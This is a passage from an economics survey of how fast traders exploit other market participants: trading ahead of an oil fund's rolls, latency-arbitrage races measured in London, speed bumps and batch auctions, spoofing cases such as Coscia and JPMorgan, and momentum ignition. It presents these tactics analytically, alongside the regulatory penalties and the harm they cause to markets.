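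The study covers the 12 rolls from March 2008 to February 2009, using records from the futures regulator that identify the account behind each trade. Over the year, the fund's sales on roll day grew from 4,445 contracts, or 1% of the day's volume in the expiring contract, to 85,055 contracts, or 16%. Bessembinder and colleagues compared roll days with the period three to seven days earlier and found that trading was slightly cheaper on roll days. The average spread fell from 1.17 to 1.13 basis points in the expiring contract and from 1.51 to 1.40 in the next month's contract. The number of accounts supplying liquidity rose from 9,698 to 10,470 in the expiring contract and from 860 to 1,416 in the next one. Prices also recovered quickly. In the expiring contract, only about 1% of a trade's temporary impact remained after a minute. In the next month's contract, 69% remained after a minute and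 33% after three.

Bessembinder and colleagues then looked for predators among accounts whose purchases and sales roughly cancelled out over the seven days around a roll. They found no increase in accounts that sold the expiring contract alongside the fund on roll day, but they did find more accounts that sold it in the days before the roll and bought it back on roll day and afterward. They count this as supplying liquidity, since these accounts bought while the fund was selling. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe the same pattern as an especially costly form of predation, in which the predators can sell before the distressed trader does. Whether it hurt the fund depends on whether the price had recovered from the early sales by the time the fund sold. The test could also have missed fast predators, because it measured each account's net trading over the whole of roll day. A firm that sold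 a minute before the fund did and bought back a minute afterward would appear not to have traded.

From 2006 to 2013, the price of the next month's contract rose relative to the expiring one by an average of 25 basis points before and during each roll. This cost the fund about 3% a year, or $10 million a month for a $4 billion fund. Much of the rise came in the days before the roll, which Bessembinder and colleagues attribute to traders buying and selling ahead of the fund. They consider the cost moderate for such large trades and compare it with the 9 to 18 basis points by which US government bond prices fall before auctions. The cost of rolling can't explain most of the fund's poor record, which the press had blamed on speculators. The fund lost 8.4% a year while the price of oil rose 4.7%, mainly because futures prices already included the cost of storing oil.

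Liquidity was better on the days the fund had announced than on ordinary days, but this comparison doesn't show what the fund would have paid if it had kept the dates secret. Some investors do keep their trading dates secret. When Vanguard switched the index that its emerging markets fund follows, it refused to say exactly when it would trade, to protect the fund from people trading ahead of it.

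### When an announcement helps

Nearly every condition favoured the oil fund. Thousands of accounts could compete for its contracts, the expiring contract recovered within a minute, and everybody knew that the fund was selling because of the calendar. The last condition was important because, for oil futures trades in general, Bessembinder and colleagues estimated a permanent impact more than twice the temporary impact. If the market had treated the fund's trades like any others, a single trader could have hurt the fund unless at least 80% of the temporary impact disappeared between periods.

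A failing hedge fund usually has none of these advantages. Only a few lenders and rivals may know about its trouble, its assets may be hard to sell, and buyers may suspect that it is selling the worst of them. Its rivals may also be close to their own limits. Brunnermeier and Pedersen agree that announcing a sale helps the seller when other traders have enough capacity to buy. They advise that any information about a large trader's positions should reach as many people as possible, since a few predators do more harm than many. They add that a public announcement could convince long-term investors that the seller is short of cash and has no bad news about the asset. The oil fund's rolls are therefore weak evidence about episodes such as August 2007 and February 2018, when funds had to unwind their positions quickly.

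Timing matters even in a market that recovers quickly. If a trade's temporary impact shrinks by 2% each second, about 30% is left after a minute. At that rate, a lone trader who sells a minute before an uninformed seller would do no harm, but one who sells a second before would. The oil fund had some protection against this because it often used contracts that guarantee the day's official closing price. The firms on the other side then had to sell in the market at times they chose, so very few people knew the minute of the selling even though everybody knew the day of the roll.

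## Taking quotes that are out of date

A market maker can lose money to faster rivals because its quotes take time to change, even if those rivals can't predict its trades as they could a forced seller's. When news makes a quote stale, a faster firm can trade against it before the market maker cancels it. Traders call this sniping or latency arbitrage (latency is the delay before a program's message reaches the exchange). The SEC listed it as a structural strategy in its 2010 release.

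Sniping takes less knowledge of the victim than the other forms of exploitation. A firm trading ahead of a fund has to forecast the fund's next orders, and a spoofer has to know how another program reads the order book. A sniper only has to notice that a quote still shows the old price and reach the exchange first. The sniper doesn't mislead anyone, and the market maker may have been about to change the quote.

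The news often comes from another market. For example, a jump in the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago makes quotes stale in index funds and related futures around the world (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, 2021). US shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one can make the quotes on all the others stale.

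### Why the market maker loses the race

Economists had long known that market makers lose money to traders with private information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that they also lose money on news that everybody receives at the same instant, because exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. When news breaks, the market maker sends a message to cancel its quote, and every other fast firm sends an order to trade against it. If all of them are equally fast, the order of arrival is random, and the market maker avoids the loss only if its cancellation arrives before every rival's order.

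Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and a market maker offers to buy 100 shares at $9.99 and sell 100 at $10.01. It has four rivals that are just as fast. On average, four ordinary investors each trade 100 shares with it between one piece of news and the next, and it makes a cent a share, or $4 in all. Then news lifts the value of the share to $10.05. The market maker cancels in time once in five attempts. Otherwise, a rival buys 100 shares at $10.01 and gains $4. The market maker's average loss is $3.20, so it keeps 80 cents of what the investors paid. Each rival wins the $4 one time in five, so it also makes 80 cents on average.

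No firm would gain by switching roles. If the market maker halved its spread, it would earn $2 from investors and lose an average of $3.60 to snipers, and it would do better as a sniper itself. If it widened the spread, a rival could profitably undercut it. In general, suppose *n* investors trade between pieces of news, each piece moves the value by *J*, and the spread is *s*. Without privately informed traders, the spread settles where

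*n* × *s*/2 = *J* − *s*/2.

The left side is what investors pay per share, and the right side is what a successful sniper gains. Neither the number of fast firms nor their speed appears in the formula. Investors fund the whole prize that the fast firms divide.

More speed doesn't end the race. If one rival buys a faster connection, it wins every time and makes $4 instead of an average of 80 cents. The others have to match it or win nothing, and once all five are equally fast, each wins one race in five again. The investors pay the same spread as before, and all five firms have paid for new equipment. Aldridge presents this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everybody worse off. Firms have built microwave links between markets, moved their programs from software into hardware and rented space on the rooftops of exchanges. They measured the race in thousandths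 of a second around 2010 and in millionths or billionths a decade later.

A slow market maker can break even at the same spread. It loses the full $4 whenever news breaks, but it earns $4 from investors between news events.

The speed of the exchange itself has a less certain effect. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarises a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange lets market makers update stale quotes sooner but also weakens the protection they get from ordinary investors' orders waiting in the queue. In the model, the spread widens only if news is frequent compared with those orders.

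### Counting the races in London

Researchers struggled to measure sniping because a firm that tries to buy at a stale price and arrives too late leaves no trace in ordinary market data. Budish and colleagues had estimated that arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and the matching index fund was worth about $75 million a year, but nobody knew how to extend that estimate to the whole market.

Aquilina and colleagues used a regulator's legal powers to get every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange, including those that failed, for 350 large UK shares over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same quote, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender couldn't have been reacting to the first, usually within about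 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, a share would have had only one or two such coincidences a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers let the winner's through first. The races took up 0.043 seconds of a share's trading day and accounted for 22% of its volume.

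Six firms won 82% of these races. They accounted for about 80% of the trading against waiting quotes but owned only 42% of the quotes that traded, which means much of the money came from slower firms. A cancellation arrived first in only about a tenth of races. The six fastest firms tried to cancel in about 35% of the races over their own quotes, while other firms tried in under 8% of the races over theirs. Aquilina and colleagues guess that the slower firms usually learned their quote had traded before they realised it was stale. Even the fastest firms lost an average of about 1.7 basis points on quotes that traded in races, while making about 0.35 on their other quotes.

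Some races were over new quotes rather than stale ones. In about 12% of races, someone had improved the best price within the previous 100 microseconds, in the direction that would attract a race. Li, Wang and Ye (2020) had predicted this pattern, in which an execution algorithm posts an unusually generous bid or ask and fast firms race to trade with it.

The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of races when measured a second later. But total race profits came to about 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 of the trading outside races. At the higher rate, a £10,000 trade costs an extra 53 pence. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading against waiting quotes by 17%. They compare race profits with spreads in a model, and assume that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors.

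The results depend heavily on how far apart two messages can be and still count as a race.

| Longest gap allowed | Races a day per FTSE 100 share | Share of all volume | Cost in basis points of all volume | Estimated cut in trading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main estimate | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

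A longer window includes slower firms that were reacting to the same news, but also firms that may have been reacting to the first trade.

Race profits closely tracked daily trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues used this relationship to estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in shares worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The worldwide figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London in the autumn of 2015, and it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where firms also race. Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency firms, said in 2016 that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth". Aquilina and colleagues found that it was widespread, but they agree that the cost is too small for ordinary savers to worry about.

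### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. Investors Exchange, or IEX, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. The delay protects orders that the exchange reprices itself. An investor can tell IEX to keep a bid at the midpoint of the best prices nationwide, and IEX's computers update it without the delay, so the price has usually changed before a sniper's order gets through. A symmetric delay doesn't help a market maker cancel an outdated quote before snipers trade against it, because the cancellation and the snipers' orders still arrive in the same sequence.

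An asymmetric speed bump delays only orders that would trade against a waiting quote and lets cancellations through at once. In the example above, the market maker could cancel nearly every time. But the exchange can't tell a sniper from a pension fund, so the fund's orders wait too. If the fund is buying on several exchanges at once, a market maker might see the fund's first purchase on another exchange and cancel before the delayed order arrives. The delay gives the market maker a head start in the race between exchanges that Mavroudis describes. The speed bump could also push costs onto other exchanges. In a model by Brolley and Cimon, described in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, informed traders concentrate on the exchange without a delay.

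US regulators' decisions on the two designs have varied. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016. The futures regulator let ICE Futures introduce an asymmetric delay in 2019, but in 2020 the SEC rejected one proposed by Cboe's EDGA exchange, finding that Cboe hadn't shown that the rule would avoid unfair discrimination between traders. In 2021, Aquilina and colleagues saw no broad consensus among regulators on what to do about fast trading.

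### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive during the interval, treats them as simultaneous, and fills them at a single price that balances supply and demand.

If news breaks 30 milliseconds into an interval, the market maker has 70 milliseconds to cancel its ask at $10.01, which is thousands of times the usual winning margin in London. Even if it fails to cancel, all four rivals bid against one another for its 100 shares until the price is close to $10.05, so the market maker loses almost nothing. Being ten microseconds faster helps only if the news arrives in the last few microseconds of the interval.

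Some economists think the interval would have to be long. *Libra* (2019), which proposes a different way for exchanges to match orders, calculates the chance that the slower of two traders wins. If the interval lasts *L* and the slower trader is *d* behind, the chance is ½ × (*L* − *d*)/*L*. A trader one millisecond behind would win only 25% of the time with a two-millisecond interval, and would need a 100-millisecond interval to reach 49.5%. But a trader ten microseconds behind would win 49.75% of the time with a two-millisecond interval. The formula also assumes that luck decides the winner when both orders arrive in time, whereas in an auction the higher bid wins.

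*Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020) models another problem with very short intervals between batch auctions. Only one fast trader may reach a given auction in time, and with nobody to bid against, it can keep the profit. Longer intervals and faster trading both bring in more competitors. Batch auctions still reduce fast traders' profits compared with continuous trading.

The main objection is that no one can trade between auctions, so prices take longer to reflect news. Aldridge cites Du and Zhu (2017), who find that when news arrives unpredictably, auctions should be much more frequent than news. An auction every tenth of a second may well be frequent enough. London had about one race per minute in each stock, so there would be about 600 auctions for every race.

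Taiwan has the longest record of trading this way. Its stock exchange shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and Twu and Wang (2018) found that market quality improved overall, with mixed effects on how efficiently prices reflected information. In 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading. Lee and colleagues (2026) found that liquidity and price efficiency then improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, while efficiency improved only marginally for large ones. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. These results are evidence against auctions five seconds apart, but Budish and colleagues had suggested an interval of a tenth of a second.

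In Aldridge's view, replacing continuous trading with batch auctions would remove the costs of the speed race but make prices adjust more slowly. The survey adds that auctions may remain valuable at the start and end of the day or for thinly traded assets. The Taiwanese results cast doubt on their value for thinly traded assets, since smaller companies gained most when the auctions ended.

In Europe, exchanges such as Cboe run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. Their use grew after new rules capped trading in dark pools. A review by the European Securities and Markets Authority found that 99.9% of the orders used a reference price set elsewhere, and about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. These auctions are therefore weak evidence of how well a market would work if auctions set its prices.

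No major exchange had adopted frequent batch auctions by 2024, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Budish and co-authors explain in later work that exchanges earn money by selling speed, through faster data feeds and space beside their computers, and would lose some of that income if speed stopped mattering. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* still cited this explanation in October 2026. Its model applies frequent batch auctions to Ethereum, a blockchain that processes transactions in twelve-second slots, by holding an auction every second within each slot.

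## Spoofing: orders placed to mislead other programs

A spoofer places orders that it intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand, and then trades at the price that results. It causes the mistake it profits from, whereas a sniper exploits quotes that are already out of date. Layering is spoofing with orders at several prices. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in US futures markets, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

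Cancelling an order is normal. Stenfors and Susai (2018), in *Spoofing and Pinging in Foreign Exchange Markets*, studied three trading days in September 2010 on EBS, an electronic platform where banks trade currencies. Traders placed €1.8 trillion of waiting orders to exchange euros and dollars, but only €17 billion of orders to trade at once, enough to fill less than 1% of the waiting ones. A market maker cancels when the price moves, and a fund may withdraw a bid because it has found shares elsewhere. A spoofer's cancellation looks the same in the exchange's records, but the spoofer hoped that nobody would trade with it, while the market maker would have accepted a trade as long as its quote was waiting.

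Spoofing is older than electronic markets. Face-to-face traders valued it as a skill before it became a crime punishable by jail (MacKenzie 2022, *Spoofing*). Programs make good targets because many of them use the balance of waiting buy and sell orders to predict prices and act within milliseconds, while a person might stop to wonder why somebody suddenly wants to sell so much.

### How one order changes a forecast

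The usual measure of that balance is the order-book imbalance. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, write it as

*I* = (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*),

where *B* is the number of shares waiting at the best bid and *A* the number at the best ask. It runs from −1, when nearly everyone waiting wants to sell, to 1, when nearly everyone wants to buy. With 400 shares wanted at $10.00 and 200 for sale at $10.01, *I* is 0.33, which points to a rise.

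A spoofer could reverse the forecast by offering another 1,000 shares at $10.01, which would bring *I* down to −0.5. But an execution algorithm with a large order to fill might buy all 1,000 immediately. Fabre and Challet say that spoofers therefore rarely use the best price and place their orders further back, where *I* doesn't count them.

Many programs also look beyond the best bid and ask. Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, use a measure that covers several price levels. It multiplies the shares waiting to buy at each level by a weight for that level, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the weighted total for both sides. A value of one half means the book is balanced. Suppose the book has 1,300 shares wanted and 1,000 for sale across the three best prices on each side, and a program weights the three levels equally.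 Somebody then offers 2,000 shares at $10.03, two cents above the best ask.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares wanted, three levels | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Shares for sale, three levels | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Imbalance at the best prices only (0 is balanced) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Imbalance over three levels (0.5 is balanced) | 0.57 | 0.30 |

A program that reads only the best prices still predicts a rise, while one that reads all three levels now predicts a fall. If the second program has shares to sell, it will sell right away at $10.00. If it is a market maker, it will probably lower its quotes. The trader who offered the 2,000 shares may already have had a small bid waiting at $10.00. Once that bid trades, the trader cancels the large order.

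Researchers disagree about how quickly the effect fades with distance from the best price. Fabre and Challet report that Tao and colleagues estimated the weights from Toronto data and found that they didn't fall steadily from one level to the next. In their own study of Bitcoin and Ether, Fabre and Challet found that orders close to the best price had the most effect, though orders several basis points away still had some.

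### The Coscia and JPMorgan cases

Michael Coscia, who ran a small New Jersey firm called Panther Energy Trading, had a programmer automate spoofing. His programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, ran for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one series of trades, the software offered five copper futures contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large orders to buy at rising prices. Other traders responded to the apparent demand, and the five contracts sold. The software then placed large orders to sell and bought five contracts back at a slightly lower price. The series took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making about $1.4 million. The fullest public account is the 2017 opinion of the federal appeals court in Chicago, in *United States v. Coscia*.

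The software's design was the strongest evidence against Coscia. It cancelled the large orders when the small one had traded, when a set number of milliseconds had passed, or when any part of a large order traded. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the order book for more than a second, while 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders did.

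In July 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, ordered Coscia and his firm to pay $2.8 million, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined him about $900,000. In 2014 prosecutors indicted him in the first criminal case under the spoofing ban. A Chicago jury convicted him in November 2015 on six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to three years in prison.

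On appeal, Coscia argued that the ban was too vague to enforce, because honest traders also place orders that they expect to cancel. A fill-or-kill order, for instance, cancels itself unless it can trade in full at once. The court rejected the argument, reasoning that the owner of a fill-or-kill order wants it to trade if the conditions are right, while Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid trading. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018. Later courts have had to apply the same test to defendants who left less evidence of their intent.

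The largest spoofing penalty so far is the $920 million that JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay in September 2020 to settle with the CFTC, the Justice Department and the SEC. According to the CFTC, from at least 2008 to 2016, traders on the bank's precious metals and Treasury desks placed hundreds of thousands of orders that they intended to cancel. Former traders later testified that they had done this by hand. A Chicago jury convicted the former head of the metals desk and its leading gold trader in 2022.

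Most spoofing cases are smaller. CFTC (2020) announced a $700,000 penalty for spoofing by one trader in Seoul, in the same S&P 500 futures that Clark-Joseph studied. Prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose orders they linked to the crash of May 2010.

### What the spoofer can lose

A misleading order is a real order, so somebody may trade with it before its owner cancels it. Tao and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a trader who wants to buy two shares. One share is for sale at each of $10, $11, $12 and so on, and in the next period all of these prices will rise or fall by a dollar. Buying immediately costs $21. Waiting costs $19 if prices fall and $23 if they rise, or $19 + $4*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of a rise. If *p* is 0.5, waiting also costs $21 on average.

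Suppose the trader waits and offers one share for sale a dollar above the best ask. Other traders read this as selling pressure, and *p* falls to 0.4. But with probability *q*, somebody buys the offered share, and the trader has to buy a third share for a dollar more than it received for the one it sold. Its average cost is $19 + 4 × 0.4 + *q* = $20.60 + *q*. Spoofing therefore costs less than buying at once only if the chance of selling the offered share is below 40%.

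The trader can tolerate far fewer fills when the misleading order is much larger than the genuine one. In the earlier example, the trader saves a cent on each of 100 shares, or $1. If somebody takes the 2,000 shares at $10.03 and the trader has to buy them back at $10.05, it loses $40. The trader comes out ahead only if this happens less than once in 41 attempts, a fill rate below about 2.4%. Coscia's large orders had a fill rate of 0.08%.

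Tao and colleagues conclude that spoofing is most profitable when the misleading order is unlikely to trade, when the trader wants to trade a large amount relative to the size of the order book, and when the book starts out roughly balanced. They assume that there is only one spoofer and that other traders never suspect spoofing.

### Why it works on traders who expect it

Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) show in *Spoofing in Equilibrium* that a perfectly rational market maker would still respond to orders that could be fake, even if everyone knows about spoofing.

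In their model, a share is worth either $99 or $101 (prices added here for illustration), with equal probability. A fraction *α* of traders know which. The rest buy or sell for reasons unrelated to its value. The market maker knows all this and sets its prices at its best estimate of the share's value, so it breaks even on average. Honest traders sometimes change their minds and cancel, each with probability *c*. A fraction *m* of traders can deal with the market maker twice, and it doesn't recognise them the second time. A trader in this group who wants to buy can place a sell order, cancel it, and then buy.

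The market maker sees a cancelled sale followed by a purchase. Two honest traders may have been responsible, in which case their orders offset each other and the share is worth $100 on average. Or it may have been one spoofer, who only ever wanted to buy, in which case it is worth $100 + *α*. The market maker weighs the two possibilities and charges

100 + *α* × *s* / (*s* + ½ × *c* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *α*²)),

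where *s* is the fraction of all traders who spoof. The part after *α* is the probability that the buyer was a spoofer.

Suppose *α* and *c* are both one half and *m* is 20%. A trader who buys directly pays $100.50. If every trader who can spoof does so, each spoofer pays $100.29, a saving of 21 cents. If only 5% of traders spoof, each spoofer pays $100.13 and saves 37 cents. More spoofing makes the market maker trust cancelled orders less, so each spoofer gains less. But some cancelled orders come from honest traders who know what the share is worth, so ignoring them completely is never the market maker's best choice. If honest traders never cancelled, a cancelled order would carry no information and spoofers would gain nothing. Williams and Skrzypacz point out that high-frequency firms that cancel often for good reasons therefore make a market easier to spoof.

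The model also implies that punishment can't easily end spoofing. If the expected penalty is 30 cents a share, spoofing remains worthwhile until 10% of traders do it, when the saving falls to 30 cents. Ending it takes an expected penalty of 50 cents, because a lone spoofer saves almost that much in a market where everybody trusts the order book.

In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, spoofers can always cancel in time, so they don't face the risk in Tao and colleagues' example. The model also replaces the order book with a market maker that posts one bid and one ask. Williams and Skrzypacz expect the result to carry over to a full order book, provided that some traders there cancel informative orders for honest reasons.

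### How common it is

Until the end of 2001, Korea's stock exchange published the total number of shares in buy orders and in sell orders, including orders priced too far from the market to have much chance of trading. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, used complete records that identify individual accounts. They found that investors placed such orders to make the totals look lopsided, and earned substantial extra profits. Roughly half of these orders accompanied day trading. The investors tended to target small, volatile companies with low share prices and less transparent management.

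In January 2002 the exchange stopped publishing the totals and instead showed the shares waiting at the ten best prices on each side, up from five. Spoofing orders then became much rarer. The drop suggests that spoofers had been targeting the totals, and that many stopped when the totals were no longer published.

Two of the same economists had already measured how common these orders were on the same exchange in *한국주식시장에서 허수주문에 관한 연구* (박, 이 and 장, 2004). About 1% of all orders met their definition, and most of those were orders to buy. Spoofers earned about 2.5% more on the money they invested than they would have by trading normally, and some extra profit remained after the rule changed.

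Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, looked for faster spoofing in 127 Canadian shares between May 2010 and July 2011, using data that also linked each order to a trader. They counted an order as spoofing if the same trader had placed a smaller order on the other side of the book less than a second earlier, and cancelled the larger order within a second of the smaller one trading or being withdrawn. The larger order also had to improve on the best price, and the trader must not have traded in its direction during that second. The average share had 128 such attempts a day, and the smaller order traded in five of them. Some of those five orders would probably have traded anyway.

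Fabre and Challet reached a much higher figure by estimating how many orders would have been profitable as spoofs. They trained a small neural network on a million orders from the exchange Coinbase to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order. They then examined 88 million orders placed over four days in December (the paper gives the year as both 2022 and 2024). For each one, they compared the gain from a better price on a genuine $100 order on the other side with the cost if the suspicious order traded. About 31% of orders worth $4,500 or more would have been profitable as spoofs, as would 7% of all orders.

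That figure measures opportunities for spoofing. The data didn't identify traders, so Fabre and Challet couldn't check whether the same trader also had a genuine order on the other side, and market makers also post large orders at several prices for protection. Some flagged orders do look suspicious, since they came in quick bursts of similar round sizes. On average, the large flagged orders were also further from the best price than other large orders (7.5 basis points compared with 4.1), and none was at the best price. The Canadian study counted only orders that improved on the best price, so it would have missed most of the orders that Fabre and Challet consider typical of spoofing. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much spoofing takes place.

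The evidence is also mixed on which markets have the most spoofing. Williams and Skrzypacz predict that it peaks in moderately liquid markets. Where few traders are informed, orders barely move the price, and where most are, a sale followed by a purchase looks suspicious. Brogaard and colleagues found such a peak when they ranked shares by trading volume, but when they ranked them by trading costs, spoofing generally kept rising with costs. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm's note on actions that US authorities brought against a fund's founder, still lists thinly traded securities as a particular risk.

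### Whether it harms traders who ignore the book

One could argue that spoofers harm only traders who chose to rely on other people's quotes, since fake orders can't fool a program that ignores the order book. Some of these traders use the book to trade ahead of large orders. Brogaard and colleagues cite one legal scholar, Montgomery, who has argued that spoofing may even improve liquidity.

In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, other traders also pay for spoofing. Without spoofing, an honest buyer who arrives just after an honest seller has cancelled would pay $100.00. If 20% of traders spoof, the market maker can't tell this buyer from a spoofer and charges $100.29, even though the buyer never looked at anyone's orders. The market maker breaks even, so honest buyers in this position pay for the discount that spoofers get. Prices also become less accurate and more volatile. In one of Williams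 and Skrzypacz's numerical examples, the average gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive widens from $1.08 to $1.19.

Ignoring the book also has a drawback. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues simulated markets with two kinds of trader, one that ignored the book and one that used it to forecast prices. The second kind made prices more accurate and increased the total gains from trade, but also made it possible for a simple spoofing strategy to distort prices and reduce those gains. In earlier simulations by Wang and Wellman, traders could change strategy once a spoofer had arrived. Fewer of them then used the book, but some still did in most of the simulated markets, so the spoofer could still mislead them.

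Brogaard and colleagues tried to measure the harm in real markets. Spoofers may prefer shares that are already volatile or expensive to trade, so a simple correlation would not show that spoofing causes harm. They therefore studied the five days after each of 12 SEC announcements of manipulation cases, when spoofing fell in Canadian shares that also traded in the US, relative to shares listed only in Canada. Using these drops, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in spoofing raises minute-to-minute volatility by 12% and trading costs, measured by how far trades take place from the middle of the spread, by 65%. They found no clear effect on the quoted spread.

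These estimates are probably too high. One of the announcements concerned a scheme to inflate the share prices of tiny companies, which could have discouraged other kinds of manipulation in the same shares. The method would then attribute all of the harm to spoofing. Brogaard and colleagues find it hard to think of other ways the announcements could have had an effect. Their plain correlation, which doesn't depend on the announcements, is still large, at 28% for the same measure of trading cost.

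*Spoofing and its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Guan, 2022) also concludes that spoofing is socially undesirable, and gives a legal rationale for treating it as unlawful in US securities markets. The objection to this view is most persuasive when the trader who falls for the fake order was itself trying to trade ahead of someone else. But exchanges send the same data to every subscriber, so a spoofer can't choose which programs respond.

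## Momentum ignition: trades made to set off other programs

In momentum ignition, a firm takes a position and makes real trades to start a price move, expecting other traders' programs to extend the move before it closes the position. A spoofer, by contrast, hopes that nobody will trade with its large order. In its 2010 release, the SEC said a firm might submit and cancel many orders while also making some trades, or might push the price down far enough to trigger other investors' stop-loss orders, whose automatic sales push it down further. The SEC thought the strategy might do the most harm in thinly traded shares, which few analysts follow and a small amount of trading can move.

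The first example overlaps with spoofing, since the firm cancels most of its orders. But Coscia moved the price with orders he cancelled, and used his real trades only to profit from the move. In momentum ignition, real trades cause at least part of the price move, which leaves the firm with a position it has to close.

Ordinary trend followers also buy when a price is rising and sell later, but they pay less for their shares if nobody notices them buying. A firm attempting momentum ignition loses money if its trades go unnoticed.

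### When pushing a price can pay

Buying pushes a price up, and selling the same shares pushes it back down. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) works out when a trader could profit from their own price impact.

Suppose every 100 shares bought raise the price by a cent, every 100 sold lower it by a cent, and these changes are permanent. A trader who buys 1,000 shares lifts the price from $10.00 to $10.10 and pays an average of $10.05 a share. Selling them takes the price back to $10.00 and brings in the same average. The trader breaks even before the spread and fees, and loses money after paying them. Splitting the order doesn't help, because ten orders for 100 shares move the price as far as one order for 1,000.

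Splitting does help if impact isn't proportional to size. Suppose a stock trades at $10, and an order for 100 shares moves the price by one cent but an order for 400 moves it by only two. A trader who buys 400 shares in four equal orders lifts the price by four cents and pays about $10.02 a share on average. Selling all 400 at once lowers the price by two cents and brings in about $10.03 a share. The trader makes $4 and can repeat the trades from a price two cents higher. Huberman and Stanzl call such a series of trades quasi-arbitrage, because the expected profit grows without limit, both in total and relative to the risk. They prove that when impact is permanent and doesn't vary over time, only proportional impact rules this out. If trades also have a temporary impact, only the permanent part has to be proportional.

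Where price impact is proportional to trade size, a firm attempting momentum ignition needs other traders to respond. In the table, the trader again buys 1,000 shares at an average of $10.05, and other programs react before the trader sells.

| What other programs do | Price when the trader starts selling | Average selling price | Profit before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10.10 | $10.05 | $0 |
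| Buy 600 shares | $10.16 | $10.11 | $60 |
| Buy 600, then sell 200 | $10.14 | $10.09 | $40 |
| Buy 600, then sell 600 | $10.10 | $10.05 | $0 |
| Sell 600 shares | $10.04 | $9.99 | −$60 |

The trader earns another $10 for every 100 shares that the other programs buy and keep. It therefore needs those programs to respond more strongly while the price is rising than while the trader is selling. Programs that sell after the trader has finished selling don't reduce its profit.

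If the spread and fees come to a cent a share, the trader loses $10 when no other program responds and makes $50 when other programs buy 600 shares and keep them. To profit on average, the trader would need that second outcome more than one time in six. The trader could also lose $70 if other programs respond to the higher price by selling.

Rules that force investors to trade can produce a one-sided response. *Optimal attacks* shows that a market can pass Huberman and Stanzl's test and still allow profitable round trips if trades now can force other investors to trade later. It derives a test for how many investors can follow a published price-based rule before the market can be manipulated.

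### Triggering a stop-loss order

A stop-loss order is one of the simplest trading programs, and it reacts to a fall in price but not to a recovery. Klimek (2020), in *Case-law of the Court of Justice of the European Union*, describes how a Dutch trading firm, IMC Securities, exploited one.

On October 11, 2005, IMC saw in data from the Amsterdam exchange that the bank ABN AMRO had placed a stop-loss order on 5,000 shares of Wereldhave, a property company. To find the price that would trigger it, IMC placed sell orders at various prices before the market opened the next day, withdrew them, and concluded that the trigger was €77.75. These tests resemble the small orders that Clark-Joseph studied, except that IMC withdrew its orders instead of trading.

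On October 19, the shares were trading between €80 and €81.30. IMC placed a bid for 10,000 shares at €73, using an order type that hid its full size. The bid was about 10% below the market price and just above €72.95, where the exchange would have suspended trading. About two minutes later, with the price around €80.40, IMC offered to sell 10,000 shares at €76.50 or higher. Part of this order traded, which took the price down to €76.50 and triggered the bank's order. The price then fell to IMC's waiting bid, and IMC bought 4,350 shares from ABN AMRO at €73. This last phase took no more than a second. Shortly afterward, the shares traded at €80.15.

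At that price, the 4,350 shares were worth about €31,100 more than IMC had paid for them, though IMC had also sold shares for as little as €76.50 to start the fall. The Dutch markets regulator fined IMC about €87,000, which a Rotterdam court reduced to €20,000.

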